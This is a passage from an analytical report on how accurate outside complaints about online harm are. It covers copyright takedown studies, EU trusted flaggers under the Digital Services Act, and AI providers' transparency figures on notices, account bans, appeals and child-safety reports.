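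| Study | What it counted | What it treated as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban and Quilter, 2002–2005 | Notices | Doubtful claim or failure to meet legal requirements | 37% |
| Urban and colleagues, Google Search, 2013 | Requests | Material is plainly the wrong work | 4.2% |
| Urban and colleagues, Google Search, 2013 | Requests | Any ground for doubt | 28.4% |
| Urban and colleagues, Google Images, 2013 | Requests | Any ground for doubt | 70.2%, or 36.8% without Miller |
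| Seng, 2011–2015 | Complaints | No link | 5.5% |
| Seng, 2011–2015 | Notices | At least one complaint with no link | 9.8% |

Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018), in *Behind the Scenes of Online Copyright Enforcement*, studied another collection of notices and found that services had removed some material on questionable grounds. This finding concerns the precision of removals, while most figures in the table concern the notices themselves. The sample was as concentrated among a few senders as the image requests were. Erickson and Kretschmer report that one sender accounted for 65% of the notices, enforcement firms for 82%, and private individuals for 1%.

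The starting figure an AI company could take from this research for the Bayes calculation therefore depends heavily on which requests it counts as false. The precision of the Google Search requests was about 96% if only wrong-work requests count as false, and roughly 70% if every doubtful request does.

### The rightsholders' reply

Rightsholders have a reasonable case for preferring the higher figure. Their software mostly targets sites that exist to share pirated files. Torrent and file-search sites accounted for about 70% of the requests in the Google Search sample, and a mistake on such a site is less likely to suppress lawful speech than a mistake on a blog. Karaganis and Urban acknowledge this but note that senders use the same methods against sites with mostly lawful content, where the risk is greater.

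Madigan and Hartline (2016), in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Notice and Takedown Debate*, object that "questionable" does not mean invalid. They argue that a remix is not automatically fair use, and that a sender may be acting in good faith even if someone could argue that it is. They also say that Google could not have had much trouble locating the material if it complied with 97.5% of requests. The fair use objection is sound, but the compliance objection is weaker, because Google could remove a reported page of search results from its index without working out which item on the page the sender meant.

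Madigan and Hartline also criticise the sample as tiny compared with 108 million requests, but this isn't a serious flaw, because the precision of a random sample depends mainly on its own size. With 1,826 requests, the 4.2% figure has a margin of error of about one percentage point. Their complaint that nearly all the data came from one search engine is much stronger, and Urban and colleagues themselves warn against applying the results to notices in general.

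Their most important objection is that the study did not measure how well takedown works against piracy. It sampled notices, so it could not count pirated copies that nobody had reported. If 950 of 1,000 requests are correct, precision is 95% whether those requests cover half of all infringing links or 1%. The other notice samples also leave out unreported copies, so they cannot measure recall. A rule that prevented mistaken notices by discouraging senders might also leave far more piracy in place.

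### When the evidence is in a provider's logs

The law students could check most copyright requests because they could see both the original work and the alleged copy. A report of AI misuse often describes only an effect, such as a fake picture or a fraudulent letter, while the request that produced it was typed into somebody's private account. This difference affects how often each kind of error is likely to occur and who can correct it.

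Reports of AI misuse should name the wrong target more often than copyright notices do. A copyright sender can confuse two films with similar titles, but the link in the notice still leads to a particular file. The woman with the fake nude could blame the wrong company because someone pasted its logo onto the picture, or the wrong man because he has a grudge against her. Someone might also have made the picture with ordinary editing software. If the provider finds the same picture among an account's saved outputs, that settles which account made it, but the report may still be true if the provider finds nothing.

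Missing information should also be more common, and a better form can only partly fix this. Google's web form almost eliminated missing signatures and declarations by rejecting notices without them, but senders still gave links to pages that listed dozens of works. Some people misunderstood the form. Seng found one who had entered "google" as the address of the infringing material. An AI company that required victims to enter the prompt would similarly get guesses. It would do better to ask for the original picture file and the date when the victim first saw it, then search its own records.

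Complaints on the wrong legal ground should be less of a problem for AI providers. A provider can act on any breach of its usage rules, which usually cover much more than copyright. If its model had written the posts, a company that bans harassment could have considered a complaint like Miller's on its merits. Most senders would not need to know which law applied, as long as staff passed each report to the right team. Staff could tell from the logs whether the model wrote a post, but not whether an accusation in it was true.

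Exceptions would still be hard to judge. An employee might report a phishing email that her own company had commissioned to train its staff. The provider's logs might show that the user described it as a training exercise, but a criminal could type the same thing, so the provider would have to ask the company for proof. Similarly, only evidence from outside the logs can establish that someone consented to an intimate image.

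Outside researchers could not measure these errors by repeating the Lumen method, because an archive of reports to AI companies would show only what people alleged. They would also need the results of the log searches, including those that found nothing. Suppose a provider receives 100 reports, confirms 30, disproves 10 and can't trace the other 60. It could truthfully announce that 75% of the reports it resolved were correct, but the share of all 100 that were correct could be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

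## Records and interviews: how trusted flaggers perform

Unlike people who send copyright notices, the European Union's trusted flaggers must satisfy a national regulator that they are qualified before platforms have to handle their notices first. The regulator can also revoke their status. So their notices should be more accurate than other people's. The evidence on this comes mostly from the flaggers themselves, through interviews and the annual reports that the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires.

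### Getting and keeping the status

*There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) gives the fullest account of the role. In October 2025 the researchers emailed all 46 organisations then on the public list of flaggers. Seven (15%) agreed to an interview in time, and one of them put forward two people. Each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers grouped the responses into six themes and presented these at a 90-minute online workshop, which some interviewees had requested so they could meet other flaggers. Seven people from five of the organisations attended, and none disputed the themes. The researchers sent no reminders and did not interview platforms or regulators, so the study reflects only the views of a small group of flaggers who chose to take part.

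Applicants submit financial and organisational records, proof of their language and legal skills, and evidence that they can recognise the kinds of illegal content they want to report. One interviewee's organisation needed six to seven months to apply, with several people working more than 200 hours in total. Another interviewee knew of organisations that had not applied because the role is unpaid. Workshop participants said the requirements differ between countries, such as how much legal expertise applicants must show.

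Applicants must also be independent of platforms. One interviewee had to show that the organisation had taken no money from platforms, or only negligible amounts. Yet Sekwenz and colleagues found platforms among the funding sources declared on the seven organisations' websites. According to Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations that commented on the Commission's draft guidelines, the draft describes such funding as "not, in itself, incompatible" with independence. The independence criterion covers only platforms, so an anti-piracy firm paid by film studios can meet it, although the firm must still show that it works objectively.

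A flagger's annual report must break down its notices by type of illegal content, but it need not include the number of removals platforms later reversed, which would be the most useful figure for judging accuracy.

Under Article 22, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, a platform must tell the regulator if one flagger sends it a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices. If the regulator sees good reason to investigate, it suspends the flagger's status during the investigation. It can also investigate on its own initiative or after a tip from anyone else. It must revoke the status if the flagger no longer meets the conditions, but only after giving the flagger a chance to answer the findings. The risk of losing their status gives flaggers a reason to be careful that most senders of copyright notices lack. However, this safeguard depends on platforms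 noticing the errors, and a platform that removes whatever a flagger reports will not find many.

The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026) on 29 May 2026. They cover how trusted flagger status is awarded, suspended and revoked, what annual reports should contain, and what technical measures platforms should take to give flaggers' notices priority. They also include a common application form. The Commission planned to adopt a final version in the second half of the year, but the text was still a draft in mid-November, according to Jahangir's *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (2026). Even the final version will not bind regulators or platforms.

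### Ninety flaggers and 47 older schemes

By 6 November 2026, regulators in 22 of the 27 member states had accredited 90 flaggers, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. According to Jahangir, they include child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations, copyright holders and private anti-piracy firms. A few are public bodies, including financial supervisors in Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal that report scams.

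About a third of the organisations in the European Commission's register in spring 2026 listed intellectual property among their fields. Protection of minors, illegal speech, and scams and fraud were also common. Some organisations have very narrow remits. The French branch of the International Fund for Animal Welfare reports only animal welfare violations, and CropLife Lietuva, a Lithuanian association of pesticide makers, reports illegal products. Debunk EU, also in Lithuania, has a wider remit that includes illegal speech, scams, intellectual property and harm to elections.

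The European Commission's *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism* (2026), released on the same day as the draft guidelines, draws on desk research and interviews to examine how the new system was working. Flaggers existed long before the DSA, and the study identified 47 voluntary schemes. According to Radel-Cormann's *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (2026), online platforms ran 31 of them, civil society groups 12 and government organisations four. The schemes most often covered intellectual property, the protection of minors and cyber violence, including against women. YouTube's Priority Flagger Program and Meta's Trusted Partner Programme are open to organisations with expertise in any of the relevant company's policies.

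The organisers of these voluntary schemes often chose members by reputation, without the DSA's common criteria or a regulator. But according to Coimisiún na Meán (2025), platforms selected members to report content that broke the platform's own terms, whereas priority under the DSA covers only illegal content. One flagger interviewed by Sekwenz and colleagues said the DSA's scope was much narrower than the organisation's daily work, which includes a good deal of harmful but lawful material. An AI provider's usage rules also forbid many things that are legal, so a voluntary scheme would suit reports of AI misuse better.

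### The flaggers' own figures

Point de Contact, a French association that takes reports of illegal content, received 122,317 reports in 2025 and classed 45,086 items as illegal, according to INHOPE's *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report* (2026). If each report concerned one item, the association's own staff judged about 37% of the reports correct. Without this first review, platforms receiving the same reports would have had to sort out the other 63% themselves.

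Services removed 97% of the illegal content overall but only 64% of the intimate images shared without consent. Intimate images could therefore have made up no more than about a tenth of the total, even if services had removed everything else. The woman with the fake nude should expect a removal rate closer to 64%. That lower rate may reflect the difficulty of checking consent, as in the earlier test on X.

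e-Enfance's *Transparency Report 2025* has more detail. The association runs France's national helpline for children facing online abuse, and describes itself as the flagger that sends social media platforms the most notices in Europe. In 2025 its staff asked services to remove accounts or content 4,150 times. They sent only 1,946 of these requests as a trusted flagger. Another 2,199 concerned private messaging services and five concerned hosting providers, none of which has to give flaggers priority. More than half of the work of this very active flagger thus fell outside the system that accredits it.

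e-Enfance sorts services into six levels by how they receive flaggers' notices:

1. a dedicated portal that recognises the flagger, tracks each notice and handles follow-up and appeals;
2. a dedicated form or email address, with priority in principle but no tracking;
3. the service's general DSA contact point, such as Shein's, with no guarantee of priority;
4. a general form or address that mentions trusted flaggers, with priority in principle but no tracking;
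5. a general form or address that does not mention them, as at Temu and Twitch, where a notice may join the ordinary queue;
6. no working way to report anything, as at Doxbin.

The next table compares these levels with the results for the nine services for which e-Enfance gives counts. The percentages are calculated from those counts. For Blogger, the report gives a removal rate of 70%, which does not match its own counts.

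| Service | Level | Notices | Removals | Removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1 | 1,021 | 845 | 83% |
| Instagram | 1 | 326 | 181 | 56% |
| Discord | 1 | 44 | 20 | 45% |
| Telegram | 2 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| Blogger | 2 | 63 | 34 | 54% |
| Snapchat | 2 | 227 | 97 | 43% |
| YouTube | 2 | 52 | 18 | 35% |
| X | 4 | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| Roblox | 4 | 7 | 0 | 0% |

Together these services removed 67% of what e-Enfance reported, but TikTok accounts for most of those removals. The other eight removed 48% of what e-Enfance reported to them. A better reporting channel did not reliably lead to more removals, since Telegram had no portal and removed far more than Discord, which had one. A reply did not reliably lead to removal either, since X answered every notice but removed fewer than a quarter of the items.

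These rates do not measure precision, because no independent reviewer examined the items. e-Enfance's staff judged each item illegal, and the platform then decided whether to remove it. When the two disagreed, as they did over 50 notices to X, either could have been wrong. The content may also have differed between services. But e-Enfance prepared all the notices, so carelessness on its part is unlikely to explain the gap of 60 percentage points between TikTok and X. Differences in the platforms' rules and effort probably explain much of it.

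A platform's agreement with a notice is also hard to interpret. A moderator who knows that a notice comes from an accredited expert may check it less closely, so the removal adds little evidence that the notice was right. The platform may also have removed a lawful post because it broke the platform's own rules. Some services only blocked content for viewers in France, which leaves a victim's pictures available everywhere else.

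The Federation of German Consumer Organisations, a flagger since June 2025, has mostly published individual cases rather than statistics. heise online's *Digital Services Act* describes a Facebook advert in which a supposed animal sanctuary on the verge of bankruptcy sold "handmade" cow shoes for €25 that were available on Temu for €3. Facebook took seven days to react to the federation's notice. The shopping site AliExpress deleted none of the three products the federation reported in 2025, including a children's toy banned from sale in the EU. Here too the federation judged its own notices, but an outsider can check a product ban much more easily than whether someone consented to a photograph. The federation has complained to the German regulator about Google's handling of its notices and now passes some cases to its lawyers.

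One of the organisations interviewed also handles product and consumer complaints, and reported "a very high success rate". Its interviewee attributed this to intellectual property being more black and white than political content. A single precision figure for all trusted flaggers would therefore depend on the share of notices that concerned counterfeit goods.

### Ten links at a time

Trusted flaggers can only report what they have time to document. An interviewee told Sekwenz and colleagues that staff monitor a platform, identify a violation, save the evidence, write the report, split it into as many as 60 smaller ones, submit them, log the time of each confirmation email, and later check whether the content is gone. e-Enfance spends 60 to 75 minutes on each report. At that rate, its 1,946 notices would take roughly 1,950 to 2,430 hours, more than one person's working year.

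Platforms' submission limits create part of this work. Meta accepts 20 links per submission. An interviewee described another platform that accepts ten, through a form that closes after an hour, so flaggers who take longer have to request access again. Reporting sixty fake nudes on one platform would take three submissions with a limit of 20 and six with a limit of ten. The German federation also encountered a limit of ten entries, and it objects to having to report automatically generated adverts by hand. Another platform required a personal phone number to set up an account, which staff could not supply because they already had private accounts there.

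Some platforms asked for the same information again and then stopped replying. Interviewees also complained that every platform has its own form, and one remembered that platforms had reacted when the organisation sent them emails instead. One interviewee suspected that platforms make reporting hard on purpose because removals cost them revenue. The researchers could not tell whether this was true, and limiting the number of links a form accepts may also protect it from overload.

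Flaggers receive no dedicated funding for this work. At one organisation, flagging falls to "whoever has time", although two people must assess each item, partly because a platform's lawyers may challenge the evidence in court. Several flaggers use software, some of it AI, to scan platforms and list suspect content for people to review. Without that review, they would risk mistakes like that of the copyright software that confused *New Girl* with *Girls*. Point de Contact has called for a fund to support flaggers.

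Lack of money also affects which misuse gets reported. An organisation can use its status only in its declared fields, and groups without 200 spare hours cannot get the status. Sekwenz and colleagues worry that people whom no flagger represents will remain unheard while the public assumes that the DSA protects them. Recall could therefore be high for pirated football matches and close to zero for an abuse that no funded organisation covers.

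The researchers' method can't establish their conclusion that trusted flagger status makes platforms quicker and more likely to act, because they had no comparable notices from organisations without the status. Several interviewees also described slower procedures than before. The earlier trial with infected websites found no statistically significant differences between senders, but none of those senders had legal priority.

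Even the time a platform takes to remove a post is hard to measure. Workshop participants disagreed about whether to count from when they submit a notice or when the platform confirms it. If a flagger submits a notice on Monday, receives confirmation on Thursday and sees the post disappear on Friday, the removal took four days by the first method and one by the second. Timing is also difficult because platforms never confirm some notices and sometimes deal with a long notice in parts.

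### Notices missing from the public data

Platforms also publish figures on how many notices come from trusted flaggers. These flaggers send about 0.1% of the notices that very large platforms receive, according to the draft guidelines as relayed by Euroconsumers. The draft nevertheless describes them as "particularly important" because of their quality and reliability. That may be right, since a flagger can spend an hour checking before sending one notice, but the share doesn't measure how accurate the notices are or how many violations they identify that other people had missed.

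Some flaggers doubt the public data. When platforms send users a statement of reasons, they also file a copy in the Commission's database. Sekwenz and colleagues showed their interviewees the database's totals for actions that followed flaggers' notices between September 2023 and November 2025. One said the data did "not reflect reality". Another, whose organisation had sent dozens of reports, thought that fewer than ten of them appeared.

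Several things could explain the gap. A platform may check content reported as illegal against its own terms first and record the removal as a breach of those terms, without crediting the flagger. A similar focus on terms can also keep content up. One interviewee's organisation cited specific laws, and the platform answered that the content did not violate its terms of service. Flaggers who reach the limit on links sometimes type the remaining ones into a comment box, and workshop participants suspected that these never reach the records. Some missing reports may have been rejected, since a platform files a statement only when it takes action. The 50 items that X left up after notices from e-Enfance should therefore have no entry.

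The database leaves out notices that failed and may undercount those that succeeded, so it cannot show what share of flaggers' notices succeed. The 0.1% figure could also be too low if platforms log some flaggers' notices as ordinary ones. But even if platforms mislabelled nine out of ten, flaggers would account for only about 1% of notices.

Mislabelling would matter more if someone used capture-recapture to estimate recall, because that method compares the list of violations flaggers found with the list the service found. If the service records a flagger's discovery as its own, the violation goes on the wrong list, and no one can detect the mistake from the records alone.

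### The charge of censorship by proxy

In Germany, critics have called trusted flaggers an "opinion police". Legal scholars make the argument more carefully. Naomi Appelman and Paddy Leerssen, whose work Sekwenz and colleagues summarise, describe three competing views of flaggers: a source of expertise that brings outsiders into moderation, an unaccountable use of public and private power, and a gesture of inclusion that barely changes who is in control. Jacob van de Kerkhof warns of "censorship-by-proxy" when the flagger is a public authority. A government order to delete a post needs a legal basis, and the person who wrote the post can contest it as an act of the state. If the same government body sends the platform a notice instead, the deletion is formally a private company's decision.

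The dispute gained a specific example on 27 October 2026, when the Commission proposed a new monitoring centre at Frontex, the EU's border agency. Jahangir reports that the centre would watch public social media posts about people smuggling and border crossings, notify platforms of illegal material and seek trusted flagger status. No EU agency or police body currently has that status. Frontex could also ask national authorities to order platforms to remove material or hand over information about users. The centre would also monitor disinformation, much of which is legal.

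Gullo (2026) reported in *European Commission Plan to Give Frontex Trusted Flagger Status Is A Threat* that 28 rights organisations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked the Commission to withdraw the plan. They predict that platforms will treat Frontex's notices as "proxy takedown orders". Their best evidence is the Commission's own draft guidelines. In paragraph 31, the Commission advises that authorities with the power to order removals should not also be flaggers, and that a department of such an authority should qualify only if it is sufficiently autonomous and has no such power itself. As an example of good practice, the draft describes a regulator that turns down a market surveillance authority because platforms could not tell whether it was writing as a flagger or as an authority. The Commission could answer that Frontex would only request orders, not issue them, but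 platforms' moderators may not recognise the difference.

The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Submission on the Draft Commission Guidelines on Trusted Flaggers* supports paragraph 31 of the draft but warns that giving any government body priority, or "privileged access" to moderation, poses serious risks to free expression.

Platforms do not automatically obey trusted flaggers. X left up 77% of what e-Enfance reported, and AliExpress deleted nothing that the German federation reported. These records support surprisingly well the standard reply to critics, which is that flaggers only notify and platforms still decide. The reply is less convincing on wrongful removal, because nobody has checked a sample of the content that platforms did remove. The students who played hosts in the laboratory game also decided for themselves, but they removed most of the lawful content because that was safer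 for them. A notice from a child protection charity puts some of the same pressure on a platform, and a notice from an agency that can have a removal order issued adds more. The case against state bodies as flaggers is therefore considerably stronger than the case against flaggers in general.

Flaggers also help undo mistakes. One organisation interviewed helps people recover credible accounts that platforms closed after malicious reports. Its interviewee also complained that large accounts had come back online after three removals because their owners appealed under the DSA. Outsiders cannot tell whether the appeals or the removals were correct.

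The political dispute harms the flaggers. heise online reports that the United States imposed sanctions on two HateAid activists, and that REspect!, the first German flagger, faced hatred and ridicule. Tech Policy Press' *The Difficult Life of Trusted Flaggers* reports that researchers in the United States who study false information online have had to defend themselves in lawsuits. An organisation that has no budget for flagging is unlikely to be able to pay for lawyers.

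### Flaggers and AI misuse

None of the flaggers in the spring 2026 register named AI misuse as its field. The register sorts organisations by the kind of illegal content they report, and AI is a way of making such content. HateAid might report a fake nude as cyber violence against women, and the Central Bank of Ireland might report a fraudulent advert with a cloned voice as a scam. Each would write to the platform that carries the material. Neither the flagger nor the platform needs to know which model produced the material for the platform to remove it.

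To help an AI provider find the account behind the misuse, a flagger would need staff who can collect original image files, the exact wording of many fraudulent letters, or the prompts and access keys in malware. These staff would also need to know each provider's usage rules.

Several flaggers could do part of this, though few organisations could do it all. CERT.LV, Latvia's institution for preventing cyber incidents, has been a flagger since March 2026, though the register lists its field as cyber violence. ABI Lab, the Italian banks' research centre, is accredited for scams and fraud and could compare cases from many banks. HateAid and the Finnish service Someturva, which deals with online harassment including intimate images, already have contact with victims.

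Trusted flaggers might have no general right to priority at an AI provider, because Article 22 may not cover private chats with a chatbot. e-Enfance sent 2,199 requests about private messages, which shows that a flagger can work without that right, under whatever procedure the company offers. The larger obstacle is probably the cost of staff time. If attribution added an hour to each report, it would roughly double the time e-Enfance now spends on one. AI providers could pay for that hour, but a flagger that depended on their money might hesitate to publish how often they ignored its reports.

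## What AI providers' own figures show

Providers should be able to tell whether an outside complaint or their own monitoring led them to ban an account, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a breakdown of bans by source. Both publish figures on notices and child-safety reports. Anthropic also publishes the number of accounts it bans, and a few smaller AI companies publish the number of complaints they receive from users. These figures suggest that companies' own scans find nearly all the child sexual abuse material the companies report, but reveal very little about how companies find scams, malware and fake pictures of adults.

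### Notices in the DSA reports

The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to publish how many notices they receive from users and from trusted flaggers, according to the European Commission's summary of the Act's transparency rules. OpenAI publishes its counts in a spreadsheet and explains in a cover letter how it compiled them.

In its 2025 data, OpenAI sorts notices by what the sender alleged, even if the reviewer found a different violation. If someone reports a picture as harassment and the reviewer removes it as a fake nude, the notice still counts under harassment. The data therefore show what people complain about, but not how often each kind of complaint is right.

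The median response times can also mislead. For a broad category, OpenAI reports the median of the subcategories' medians, without weighting them by number of notices. Suppose one subcategory has 900 notices and a median of 100 hours, while two others have five notices each and medians of one and two hours. The category's median would be two hours, even though about half of the notices took at least 100 hours to get a response.

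Anthropic's first *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features that fall under the DSA. It describes a "dual-pillar framework" of proactive detection and user reports, but the overview's list of what the data contain includes only proactive detection and the web links that Anthropic's search provider blocks at Anthropic's direction.

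Dividing a company's notices by its bans would not give the share of misuse that outsiders found. The notices come from the EU and concern particular features, while the ban total may cover all the company's users and products. Many notices may also concern one account. OpenAI's count of actions has a similar problem, because OpenAI counts each action separately when it takes several against the same item, and it classes warnings as suspensions.

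### What "own initiative" includes

DSA reports list action that follows a notice separately from own-initiative moderation. The own-initiative figure can include action prompted by a user's complaint, so it may overstate what the company found by itself.

The EU's reporting template excludes from "own initiative" only decisions that follow a government order or an Article 16 notice. A complaint that something only breaks a company's rules may be neither. Maynard, in *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6*, concludes from this wording that action on such complaints counts as own initiative. Others would exclude action on anything that arrived through a report button, and the Commission has not settled the question.

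If a woman reports a fake nude of herself through OpenAI's Article 16 form, her report counts as a notice. If a colleague finds the picture in a shared ChatGPT conversation and reports it as a breach of OpenAI's rules, the company might record the removal as its own initiative, even though his report prompted it.

OpenAI's reports do not make clear whether it counts user reports as notices or as own-initiative moderation. Its report for 2024 described user reports and "external reports" in the section on own-initiative moderation, alongside its automated scans. Its 2025 letter describes own-initiative measures as "both proactive and reactive". "Reactive" may refer to complaints, though it could also mean action after an automated alarm. The letter also mentions "user reports" in its notes on the notice table, so OpenAI may have classified them differently in the two years. A rise in notices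 between those years would not necessarily mean that more people had complained. It is also unclear how OpenAI would have classified the 20 test reports from CCDH, which described ChatGPT's answers as harmful rather than illegal.

Counting only formal reports can greatly understate how much outsiders find. Discourse, which makes forum software, reports that users of its own discussion site flagged 2,216 items and automation flagged 1,648, so users raised more than half of the flags. It also reports that the public sent no formal reports of illegal content.

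Large platforms also label the source of their decisions in very different ways. Maynard compared the statements of reasons they filed for the second half of 2025:

| Service | Own initiative | Article 16 notice | Other notification |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Nearly 100% | 0.04% | 0% |
| Pornhub | 83.7% | 0.01% | 16.3% |
| Snapchat | 28.2% | 71.8% | 0.01% |
| X | 0% | 0% | 100% |

X filed far fewer statements than it took actions, so its row may not be typical even of X's own actions. People surely report videos on TikTok, and X surely removes some posts that nobody has reported, so most of the variation probably comes from how each company fills in the form.

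Those labels also limit what the most direct European figure on AI-made content can show. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) examined platforms' statements about synthetic media and found that notifications other than Article 16 notices accounted for about 299,000 decisions, or 0.20%. Formal notices, including those from trusted flaggers, were marginal. The paper concludes that platforms start most of this moderation. That is plausible, but the figures would look the same if platforms recorded users' complaints as own-initiative decisions. The data also come from platforms that carry synthetic media, which are often not the companies whose models made it.

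Unity, which makes software for building video games, gives a clearer split. Its *Digital Services Act - Transparency Report* lists content detected by automation and content detected by user report on separate lines.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans.

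The 11.4 million closed accounts include some that were not misused. Anthropic also closes accounts for breaking its consumer or commercial terms, or its Supported Region Policy, which limits where people may use Claude. A student who uses Claude to check her homework in an unsupported country can lose her account. The ban is correct under the policy, but she has harmed nobody, so there is no victim to complain and little for a security firm to find.

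Counting bans for misuse together with other bans makes outside reports look less important. Suppose 10 million of the bans had nothing to do with misuse, and outsiders had found 7,000 of the other 1.4 million accounts. They would have found 0.5% of the accounts banned for misuse, but only 0.06% of all banned accounts. Anthropic does not publish how many of its bans were for misuse.

The appeals don't provide an overall error rate either, because people appealed only about 3.5% of bans. Anthropic overturned about 11% of those. The share of all bans that were mistaken would be about 0.4% if every ban that wasn't appealed was correct, or about 11% (1.2 million accounts) if those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones.

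Errors may be rarer among bans that users didn't appeal, because someone who runs a hundred throwaway accounts for spam will probably replace them without writing to Anthropic, while a person who has lost a year of work has good reason to object. But an innocent casual user may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing. Anthropic also decides the appeals itself, so it may uphold a mistaken ban or reinstate someone who did break the rules. Some of the appeals may concern bans from before January.

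Online platforms in the EU reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested over two years, according to European Commission figures reported by the news agency Agence Europe. Anthropic's reversal rate of 11% is much lower, but that doesn't show that its bans are more accurate, because a company can lower its rate by rejecting more appeals, and deleting a post is a different decision from closing an account.

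Comparing bans that followed a complaint with bans that followed an automated alarm would be useful for assessing outside reporting. If Anthropic overturned 30% of the bans that followed complaints and 10% of those that followed alarms, that would suggest it trusted complaints too readily.

### Child-safety reports at AI companies

US law requires companies that discover child sexual abuse material to report it to NCMEC, the American clearing house, through the CyberTipline. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*, which doesn't show how the company found the material. Anthropic sent 15,079 and gives a partial breakdown.

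| How Anthropic classifies the report | Reports, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Match with a known image | 12,614 |
| New image found by a classifier | 2,018 |
| Other, such as grooming or trafficking | 193 |
| Not in any published category | 254 |

The breakdown has no line for outside tips. The first two lines group reports by how Anthropic found the material and the third by the kind of harm, so the 193 reports in the third line could include some prompted by tips about grooming. The three lines also add up to 254 fewer reports than the total. If all the reports in the first two lines came from Anthropic's own scans, outsiders prompted at most 447 reports (the 193 plus the 254), or 3% of the total.

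Outsiders can't see private uploads or report what a scan has already caught and removed, so even 3% would not mean that they could find only 3% of such misuse.

A few companies have published their own detections alongside their user reports. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collected these figures for the child-protection non-profit Thorn from AI companies that had promised to prevent this kind of abuse. Thorn did not audit the figures. The table adds Stability AI's separate figures for April 2024 to April 2025.

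| Company | What it does | What it detected or reported | User reports about child abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai | Hosts image models and a public gallery | 338,292 prompts | 13,156 |
| Invoke | Runs an image-generation service | 3,302 prompts | 0 |
| Stability AI | Makes image and video models | 13 reports to NCMEC | 0 |
| Mistral AI | Makes language models | No abuse images; it was still auditing text | 0 |
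| Metaphysic | Makes video for film studios | Nothing | 0 |

Civitai's two figures count different things, so it would be misleading to add them together and conclude that users found 4% of the misuse. The 338,292 are requests that people typed, and one person can type hundreds of them. The 13,156 are complaints about violations involving models, the files that members upload for others to make pictures with, and many of those complaints can be about the same model.

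Some complaints also covered problems that Civitai's own checks could miss. The company did not test new models for their ability to produce abuse material before hosting them, and acknowledged that this could delay the discovery of harmful ones. Some models produce harmful output only with particular prompts, which users may find first. Civitai took down 282 models that could produce abuse material, but it does not break that figure down by how it found them. Complaints about such models are closer to flaw reports than to reports of misuse.

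The zeros have different explanations. Only Metaphysic's staff can use its models, so outsiders have almost nothing to report. Invoke serves the public, and said it had not yet identified a case in which its software missed an abusive prompt. This is weak evidence that there were no misses, because user reports are one of the main ways Invoke could learn of one, and it had received none. People who see its pictures elsewhere may also be unable to tell that they were made with Invoke.

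Civitai's gallery makes the first step of the detection chain much easier because members can see what others publish. In 2024, Civitai received 586,800 reports of all kinds and acted on 338,500, or 58%. It also removed 730,000 images that year. If every report it acted on had concerned a different image, reports would account for 46% of the removals, a far larger role than the child-safety figures suggest. The true share could be much lower, since some reports concerned models or users, and several can concern the same image. Civitai also doesn't state in its summary who sent the reports. The 58% action rate doesn't measure precision, because a moderator may close an accurate report without action if a colleague has already removed the image.

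### A million reports that Amazon withdrew

Amazon AI Services submitted the largest set of AI-related reports in 2025, and almost all of them were wrong. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* confirms that the company's scans of training data produced more than 1.1 million of that year's 1.5 million AI-related reports.

Amazon gives the exact number of reports as 1,098,047. After human reviewers examined the files, it concluded that 99.6% were false positives and withdrew 1,093,671 reports, leaving 4,376.

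Amazon's review contradicts the earlier account, relayed by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, that all the reports from the first half of the year matched known abuse images. The reports were unreliable as well as unhelpful, so the episode is much closer to Takáts's model of crying wolf than it first appeared. Amazon may have set its scan to accept loose matches. Loose matching does little harm when the only result is a harmless picture missing from the training data, but it does more when every match also becomes a report to NCMEC.

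Outside reports to Amazon were far more accurate. Child-protection hotlines, including NCMEC and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, sent it 676 notifications in 2025 about content on its services. Amazon confirmed 595 of them (88%) and took 1.22 days on average to act on a hotline report. The notifications concerned 208 accounts, of which 133 (64%) held confirmed material. The rate per account was lower evidently because some accounts attracted many correct notifications.

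| | Training-data scan | Hotline notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected cases | 1,098,047 | 676 |
| Confirmed by Amazon | 4,376 | 595 |
| Precision | 0.4% | 88% |

Amazon's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much outsiders contributed. Hotlines accounted for 595, or about 2%, of the company's 26,500 confirmed reports to NCMEC for the year. Automated scanning of Amazon Photos, a storage service, identified 3,069 accounts, so the hotlines' 133 accounts are about 4% of the combined total, if none appears in both groups. These cases involve stored and hosted files, not misuse of Amazon's AI models. Hotlines may do worse with AI misuse, which is harder to attribute to an account.

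Removing Amazon's reports also changes the apparent growth in AI-related abuse, which was more than twentyfold in a year. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* divides the reports that did not come from Amazon into these groups:

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Using AI on an abuse file, with no text prompt included | 145,000+ |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to tell what | 133,000+ |
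| Trying to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a prompt | 30,000+ |
| Abuse material in other companies' training data | 12,000+ |
| Generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |

These add up to about 330,000, still roughly five times the 2024 total of 67,000, though some of the rise may reflect companies scanning more. NCMEC could not tell how anyone had used AI in two-fifths of the 330,000.

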